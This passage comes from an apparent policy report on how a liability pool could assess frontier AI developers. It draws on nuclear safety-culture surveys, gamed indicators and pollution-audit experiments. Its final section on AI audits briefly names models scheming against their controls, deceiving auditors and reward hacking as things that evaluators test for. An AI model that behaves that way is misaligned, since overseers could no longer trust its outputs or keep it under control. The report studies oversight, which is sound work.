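| Repeated patterns in these findings that concerned the NRC | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
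| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Sites with better scores generally had fewer problems, but the relationship is modest. The same-year correlation with emergency shutdowns is −0.37, so survey scores account for about 14% of the variation in shutdowns. If both measures followed bell curves, the better-scoring of two randomly chosen sites would have fewer shutdowns about 62% of the time. Knowing which site scored better would therefore multiply the odds by about 1.6, a weaker signal than failing the surprise drill in the earlier example, which multiplied the odds by four.

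The separate factors are less reliable than the overall score. Training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010 (−0.46), but this weakened to −0.09 in 2011. A pool that had used training scores to set the next year's premiums would have been using a measure with almost no correlation with shutdowns that year. The factors also overlap heavily, and management commitment alone has a correlation of 0.98 with the overall score.

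In Morrow and colleagues' analysis, the nine factors together accounted for 23–52% of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. With only 63 sites, nine random variables would account for about 15%, and the usual statistical adjustment for this lowers the range to 10–43%.

The most consistent link was between a questioning attitude and allegations to the NRC. Sites where staff saw less willingness to question things had more allegations in both years (correlations of −0.41 and −0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees may go to the regulator when they have less confidence in their plant's own process. This explanation fits the comparison between internal and external concerns, although the finding comes from one survey.

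The study can't show that a better culture caused better performance. Staff who had just lived through several shutdowns might have rated their plant lower because of them. The 2011 results reduce this worry but do not remove it, because a plant with lasting problems would have low scores and poor performance every year, and the study did not adjust for earlier performance. A shortage of money could also damage both training and equipment. The same difficulty arises in *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (2006), an Idaho National Laboratory study that used human errors to predict allegations and allegations to predict human errors.

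The study also cannot show whether culture prevents catastrophes, because none occurred in the two years it covers. The scores predict events such as shutdowns and impure water, and a pool has to assume that these share causes with a disaster, just as it assumes near misses do.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Frontier AI developers have no comparable survey, so outsiders mostly learn about their culture from disputes. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's response to the attack.

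Balesni and Korbak claim that OpenAI dismissed them because of their contacts with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without details and not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR.

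*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, although she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier.

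OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It said in a statement that an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI suspected a leak about the design of its models. Security staff examined three researchers' personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in the app Signal. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

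An outsider can't tell which account is right. A developer has an interest in protecting its designs, particularly from the rivals who would be its fellow members in a pool. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. This suggests that OpenAI had tolerated open criticism at least until then. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

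A pool could do better by having a neutral assessor read the investigation file in confidence and compare how OpenAI treated the researchers with how it treated other employees. The security team also questioned other people about the leak. If several of them had used Signal to talk to outsiders and only the critics lost their jobs, retaliation would be the more likely explanation. If OpenAI had fired everyone who broke the same rule, its account would be more convincing.

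The effect on other staff may not depend on the true reason. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute, but the fear is plausible if employees do not know where the limits are. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

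Until staff know the rules, cautious employees will tell assessors less about the culture. Even when employees speak candidly, the other members may not learn what they said. Under an agreement from November 2026, the evaluator Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently, thezvi reports.

The California Attorney General has blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), but no court has tested the claim.

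### Whistleblower channels and protections

A nuclear worker whose managers ignore a concern can take it to the NRC. AI employees have no equivalent regulator. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this leaves out dangers that are not yet illegal. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

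Some states have begun to fill the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group the act protects. The act now covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not qualify. The act also does not list private evaluators such as METR among those who can receive a protected report.

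Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The bill dates from May 2025 and was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would also protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

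These laws matter to a pool partly because they make the records more trustworthy. A lack of external complaints is some evidence of a healthy culture if staff can safely complain outside the company, but very little evidence if they can't.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most explicit about culture itself. Developers can voluntarily follow this 2025 code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what would indicate one. In its examples, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about risk. The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against those who use it. Another example is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

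### What happens when premiums depend on the score

A favourable survey would then help a developer with its regulator. If a pool also based premiums on the survey, the developer would have two reasons to want a high score, and it could raise its score with very little effort.

The data from Morrow and colleagues imply that differences between sites accounted for only about 6% of the variation in individual answers, and the rest came from differences among people at the same site. Site averages were therefore typically within about 0.2 points of the industry average of 5.61. If one in five respondents at an average site had marked every answer one point higher, the site's score would have risen by 0.2 points, moving it from the middle of the ranking to roughly the top fifth.

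This could happen without anyone lying. A manager could run the survey just after bonuses arrive, or remind staff how much a bad result would cost the company. Many respondents at an AI developer own shares, so an honest low answer could cost them money even though it is anonymous. As far as Morrow and colleagues report, no premium depended on the survey behind the 2010 correlations, so those correlations do not show how well the scores would predict safety once money was at stake.

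The other instruments have the same weakness. As with near misses, charging members for recorded concerns would encourage them to record fewer. If a pool rewarded members for recording many concerns, staff could file trivial ones.

Linking a survey to premiums can also damage the culture it measures. Carroll argues that staff take a message from every survey, and that they look closely at whether managers want to listen or only to please a regulator. The project at the plant he studied led to private feedback for three senior managers, and by his account at least two of them then tried to change behaviour that staff had found aggressive or controlling. Staff have less reason to answer frankly if they know that doing so raises the company's premium, and managers would then lose the information they need to make such changes.

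A pool could still use surveys to decide where to send interviewers, since an extra visit costs a member much less than a higher premium. Low scores would be more useful than high ones, because managers and shareholding staff would both have reasons to want high scores. A member that scored badly anyway would deserve an early visit, while a high score could mean a good culture or a well-timed survey.

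## How process indicators are gamed, and which checks have reduced it

A member games an indicator when it improves its score without becoming safer, for example by running its safety survey just after bonuses arrive. Members can do this in four ways. Suppose a pool cuts the premium of any member that holds 12 emergency drills a year. A member could report falsely, claiming 12 drills after holding eight. It could shift effort to what the pool measures, holding all 12 drills but cutting maintenance to make room for them. It could adopt the procedure only on paper, holding 12 drills in which everyone has read the script beforehand. Or it could choose a lenient checker, such as an inspector known for passing everyone.

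An independent count of the drills would expose the false report but not the scripted drills or the neglected maintenance, because in those cases all 12 drills took place.

### BP's injury rates before the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170 (Department of Energy, 2007). Before the explosion, BP had been improving on a safety measure that many companies track, the number of personal injuries to workers, including slips and falls.

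The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. BP set up and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former Secretary of State. The panel interviewed staff, visited refineries, ran a survey and read documents (Rodriguez 2011). It concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance" (quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*). Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions.

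The panel's technical consultants found problems that the injury rates had not reflected. Staff at BP's five US refineries had ignored thinning in critical pipes, and equipment tests were overdue or badly done. Employees understood little about the dangers of the process, and none of the refineries had learned properly from near misses, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*.

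An injury rate can fall without any drop in the risk of a catastrophe, but it is a tempting indicator because injuries are common enough to count. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a one in a hundred yearly chance of an explosion that injures 170 people. Explosions add an average of 1.7 injuries a year, and in 99 years out of 100 they add none. If managers halve the minor injuries by improving floors and ladders, the injury rate falls by half in a year without an explosion, but the risk of an explosion stays the same. That risk may rise if the money came from the pipe inspection budget, a problem covered by Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model.

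The panel called BP's reading of the figures a mistake, so BP may not have gamed them deliberately. The effect on a pool is much the same, because a member that sincerely believes in a misleading indicator will put its effort into improving that indicator. It will also be harder to argue with than a member that knows it is cheating.

Companies still use worker injuries as evidence of safety in general. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' trade association, has advertised that firms in its safety programme, Responsible Care, are four times "safer" than manufacturing as a whole, but the comparison is about worker safety. The best-known study of whether firms adopt safety procedures only on paper also examined Responsible Care.

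### Responsible Care with and without outside certification

The trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. As with nuclear power, one company's accident had damaged the reputation of the others. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

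Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for results. One of them called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

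*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic is far worse than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

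Large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. Before 1990, members and non-members had been cutting their emissions at about the same rate. After the programme began, non-members' yearly cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by less than two. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but firms outside the programme accounted for most of the acceleration.

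King and Lenox conclude that some firms joined for the reputation and skipped the work because there were no penalties. Their data fit this explanation but can't prove it, because emissions don't show what managers intended. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully. A stricter test compared each firm with itself over time. Members still fell behind on total emissions, but their disadvantage relative to similar plants was no longer statistically significant. The models also explain only a few per cent of the variation in how fast firms improved. The safest reading is that the programme did not make its members cut pollution faster than other firms.

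King and Lenox also point out that membership could protect a company legally, since it could cite its participation after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and was not negligent. A liability pool would create the same temptation to join for legal protection if courts treated its certificate as proof of care, and the members with the most to hide would value the certificate most.

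In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that the association had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. The association had also announced that outside auditors would certify every member. The audits started in 2005, and all members had to complete them by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. Auditors visited both headquarters and plants, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), an early draft of their study.

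Critics had asked for third-party certification, but it seems to have changed very little. The final version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Because accidents are rare, the second study could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions result is harder to dismiss because plants report emissions every year.

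One likely reason is that the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, regardless of its emissions. A company with unambitious goals and good paperwork could pass. Also, by 2002 the law already required 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, so certifying them may have added little.

Outside audits of management systems are sometimes useful. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, in which certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. But plants choose whether to seek certification, which may partly explain the difference. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King still lists impartial checking among the features of successful programmes, together with pressure from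 campaigners or the threat of regulation.

INPO had that kind of backing from the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. Both times the NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors who measure pollution can still report it falsely. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and sample its air and water emissions.

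The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to hold technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. The regulator could fine a plant or cut off its electricity and water.

Plants reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors and plants said a report could be bought for $200 to $300. At those prices, auditors could not have taken all the samples, and presumably they made up some of the numbers.

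Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants in two regions that were due for this type of audit and chose about half at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
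- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The average stayed at $900.

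The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineering colleges to a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors in advance.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the repeat checks found 59% of plants above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously low.

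The table covers all the pollutants, using figures derived from the study's estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but some cheating continued. Its auditors still reported 39% of their soot and dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

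Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, which helps separate the effect of the firm from the effect of who hired it. The share of readings these firms reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The same firm was much more willing to report a violation when the plant couldn't dismiss it. If a pool's members still hired their own inspectors, looking for more honest inspectors probably wouldn't do much to reduce false reports.

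Better reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system had average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.3 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 60 milligrams per litre from an average of 191 at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. Even the improved plants would have been far above the legal limit of 30.

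The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, perhaps because the regulator rarely threatened closure or cut off a plant's power when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Part of the measured effect also comes from a few extremely dirty plants that still hired their own auditors. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

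Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in each year under both systems, and the dirtiest plants may have been especially likely not to file. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors and repeat checkers might eventually start to collude. They also introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. However, the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay change had some effect.

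### Rules for a pool's own checks

The pool should assign assessors to members and pay them from common funds, with a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The fee has to be high enough to cover the real work, which in Gujarat meant nearly doubling the price. Higher pay would probably not have been enough without checks. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

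Central payment has a weakness that could not appear in the experiment, because the researchers raised the money. A pool's members fund it, and each wants strict inspections of the others and a lenient one for itself. Under a negligence rule, all of them may prefer low standards, as Trout warned. A plant might also reward an assessor in ways no fee schedule covers, such as a job offer a year later.

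The Baker panel is a partial counterexample, since it was harsh even though BP paid for it. But its members had public reputations to protect, and a federal agency had asked for the review and was watching. Routine inspections get much less attention. Duflo and colleagues similarly note that when a few large firms dominate an audit market, those firms have more reputation to lose, but they think recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

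A second team should redo a random share of inspections, and the first team's pay should depend on how closely the results match. In Gujarat, a set of audit reforms that included these checks cost an estimated $1,300 per plant, while the benefits from cleaner air and water were tentatively put at $7,300.

A 20% rate worked there partly because each auditor visited many plants. If each visit has a one in five chance of being repeated by a second team, an auditor who falsifies ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one repeated. In a pool of five firms, an assessor might inspect one member a year and, at the same rate, wait five years on average for a repeat. Small pools therefore need to repeat a much larger share of their inspections, perhaps all of them in part. Redoing a two-week review by 20 people would be expensive, but a second team could redo a few randomly chosen items in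 a day or two.

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the audit, while the repeat checkers came unannounced. Part of the gap between their readings may therefore reflect plants that cleaned up for the audit. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because plants under the new system also knew the audit date, and the gap between their two sets of readings was far smaller.

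Surprise inspections are easy when an inspector only needs to sample a chimney's emissions. They are harder when the inspector has to interview managers who may be travelling, or enter a site with tight security. A surprise visit will also coincide with a planned event, such as a reactor startup, only by luck. A pool could announce its long reviews and reserve short, unannounced visits for things a member can fake for a day but not for a year, such as night-shift staffing.

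Gujarat already required rotation through its three-year limit, but auditors reported falsely anyway. A plant could still replace one lenient firm with another. Rotation is likely to help only if someone other than the inspected firm picks the next auditor.

Changing assessors often also wastes what they have learned about a company. If an assessor needs three months to understand a complicated company, changing assessors every year spends a quarter of the inspection time on learning, while changing every three years spends about 8%. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where a client's business is hard to learn.

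The Gujarat experiment provides no evidence on whether changing indicators reduces gaming, because its auditors measured the same pollutants throughout. The argument for changing them comes from cases like BP's, where a company paid too much attention to one number. After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP's executives adopt new indicators.

One way to change which indicators count each year without arguing over the list is to publish 20 and draw three at random after the year ends. A member that had worked on only three would have less than one chance in a thousand of those three being drawn. It would do better to spread its effort across all 20, though it would still have no reason to work on anything outside the list.

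The pool cannot tell whether a member is improving if it uses different indicators each year, such as near misses one year and overdue tests the next. It could avoid this by collecting all 20 indicators every year and letting only the three it draws affect premiums. But members would then have to pay for data that mostly doesn't affect their premiums, and they might compile it carelessly.

### Risks that nobody can measure

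These rules worked in Gujarat because a second team could return to the same chimney ten days later and repeat the reading in the same way. The repeat reading gave the researchers a figure close to the true one, and they could pay auditors for matching it. A second inspector can also recheck some of what a pool monitors, such as whether a member ran a test on the date it claimed, how many people were on duty, or whether an incident log has missing entries. The Gujarat result should carry over fairly well to false reporting about facts of this kind.

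Inspectors cannot directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. Two assessors who both judge a plant safe may share a blind spot, and paying them to agree could make the problem worse. Suppose a plant has a hidden fault that a typical second assessor would find 30% of the time. A first assessor who finds the fault has a 30% chance of earning the agreement bonus by reporting it and a 70% chance by reporting nothing.

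A pool could reduce this problem by having the second assessor verify what the first one reported instead of starting from scratch, because a crack is much easier to confirm when someone has said where to look. But this protects only the assessor who finds something, and it would not reveal problems that both assessors missed.

Planting known faults would help with that. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. With the consent of a member's senior managers, a pool might slip ten false entries into that member's maintenance records. An inspector who finds seven has shown some diligence, but with only ten entries the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The test covers only faults that somebody thought of planting,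 and those faults would have to be harmless.

For most of what matters in a catastrophe, a pool will have to judge whether its members' procedures are good enough. That is closer to Responsible Care certification, which had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents, than to measuring a chimney's emissions. The cuts in Gujarat came mainly from plants that risked losing their electricity because their readings were many times the legal limit. A pool can make a similar threat to its worst members, such as expulsion, but it will have no comparable measurement to show how far a member falls short.

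## What rivals and assessors can now see inside frontier AI developers

A pool of AI developers would have to judge its members mainly by their procedures, because no inspector can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly. At the end of 2026, it could start with what developers publish and the grades outside groups give them. A few assessors are also starting to work inside the companies, but other developers have no right to see most of what these assessors find.

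### Documents that anyone can read

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework that lists the capabilities they consider dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they promise to have ready when a model gains those capabilities. A pool could check each member against its own promises, but the member can rewrite them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One member's careless release could therefore give another a reason to lower its standards.

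Developers also publish system cards, which report how a new model performed in safety tests. Outsiders run some of these tests. OpenAI's post *Strengthening safety with external testing* (November 2025) lists several kinds of outside work, including reviews of its testing methods and sessions in which experts try a model on real tasks from their field. But the developer decides what goes into the card. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI names the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and says it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". In another answer in the survey, the respondent declines to identify the outside testers.

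Pattern Labs, which has since renamed itself Irregular, is the testing firm that ITPro linked to "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A pool that rewarded members for the number of outside testers they hired would have given OpenAI credit for hiring a firm whose mistakes may have contributed to an incident.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, uses such surveys and public documents for its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives each developer a letter grade. In July 2025, Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. These grades are too close together to be a basis for premiums, and a company can improve its grade by explaining itself better.

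Transparency scores have the same problem. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's research centre CRFM awards a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can opt out. That information is useful to website owners, but assessors can learn almost nothing from it about the chance of a catastrophe.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but these reports aren't automatically public, so other developers in a pool wouldn't automatically see them either. Legislators dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits from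 an earlier draft.

### Four levels of assurance

A document can only show what a developer claims, so the next step is to let someone check those claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The lead author, Miles Brundage, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits. Its other authors include Trout and staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the organisations that now assess OpenAI. Many of the authors therefore have a professional interest in more auditing.

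| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they can and cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and written reasoning, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; formal statements by the company | Can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps in documents. Cannot find anything the company hides |
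| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Can find sloppy work, ignored policies and selective reporting of tests. Cannot find secret training runs or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model; accounts of computing use; internal messages about safety; all relevant staff | Can find most concealment and corner-cutting. Can still miss sophisticated deception |
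| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus several independent audit teams, short-notice inspections and tamper-evident logs | Can rule out deception serious enough to matter |

For example, an AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and that managers followed the release rules.

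A pool that wants to identify careless members needs at least AAL-2, the lowest level at which auditors can detect negligence. At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on the company's own account of how it works. Even at AAL-2, they assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving them and that the areas they sample resemble the rest. These assumptions are reasonable when an audit has few consequences. If a member could lose tens of millions of dollars or its place in the pool over a bad result, it has a stronger reason to deceive auditors, so the pool needs a higher level.

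In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and would be ready for AAL-2 by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommended that every frontier developer start with AAL-1 and that the most advanced ones soon move up to AAL-2.

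They also warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want audit conclusions to expire when the conditions behind them change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving things such as safety culture in depth, do extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor what changes daily. INPO can review a reactor every two years partly because the reactor changes little in that time.

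### Accenture at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, and assess the models' alignment, meaning whether they do what their developers intend.

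In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises embedded evaluators "access comparable to an employee's". They would watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. They could also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. That would cover much of what a pool wants to know. But Anthropic had not yet settled many of the details, and it pointed out that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The announcement therefore doesn't show what Accenture will be free to publish.

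Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Together that averages at least $400 million a year, nearly four times INPO's budget. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

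Accenture's independence is open to question because Anthropic chose it and pays it, much as the plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with conditions for independence. They argue that a frontier developer should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition, because in December 2025 it announced a business group with Anthropic and a plan to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

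Accenture depends less on its client than a small audit firm in Gujarat did. If it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, it would get $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion revenue. But the people who write the findings work for Faculty, a much smaller business, and losing the contract would matter far more to them.

Anthropic defends the arrangement as temporary. It is funding Accenture directly because it considers the work important and urgent, but it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. Meanwhile, it plans to try different evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It is talking to METR about embedded work that METR would pay for itself.

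Some doubts about METR would remain even if it covered its own costs. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Developers, evaluators and their donors know each other well, so a pool might struggle to find experts who are unconnected to them.

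### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access soon after Amodei did. On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including a principle that gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

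OpenAI expects the access to help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", and it argues public reports will show people more clearly how developers manage risk. It also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September.

The most detailed terms are those of Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the public statements by OpenAI and Apollo that thezvi quotes.

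| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and would anyone notice? | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring)? |
| Time | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Material | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally; their raw reasoning; past transcripts; safety documents |
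| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
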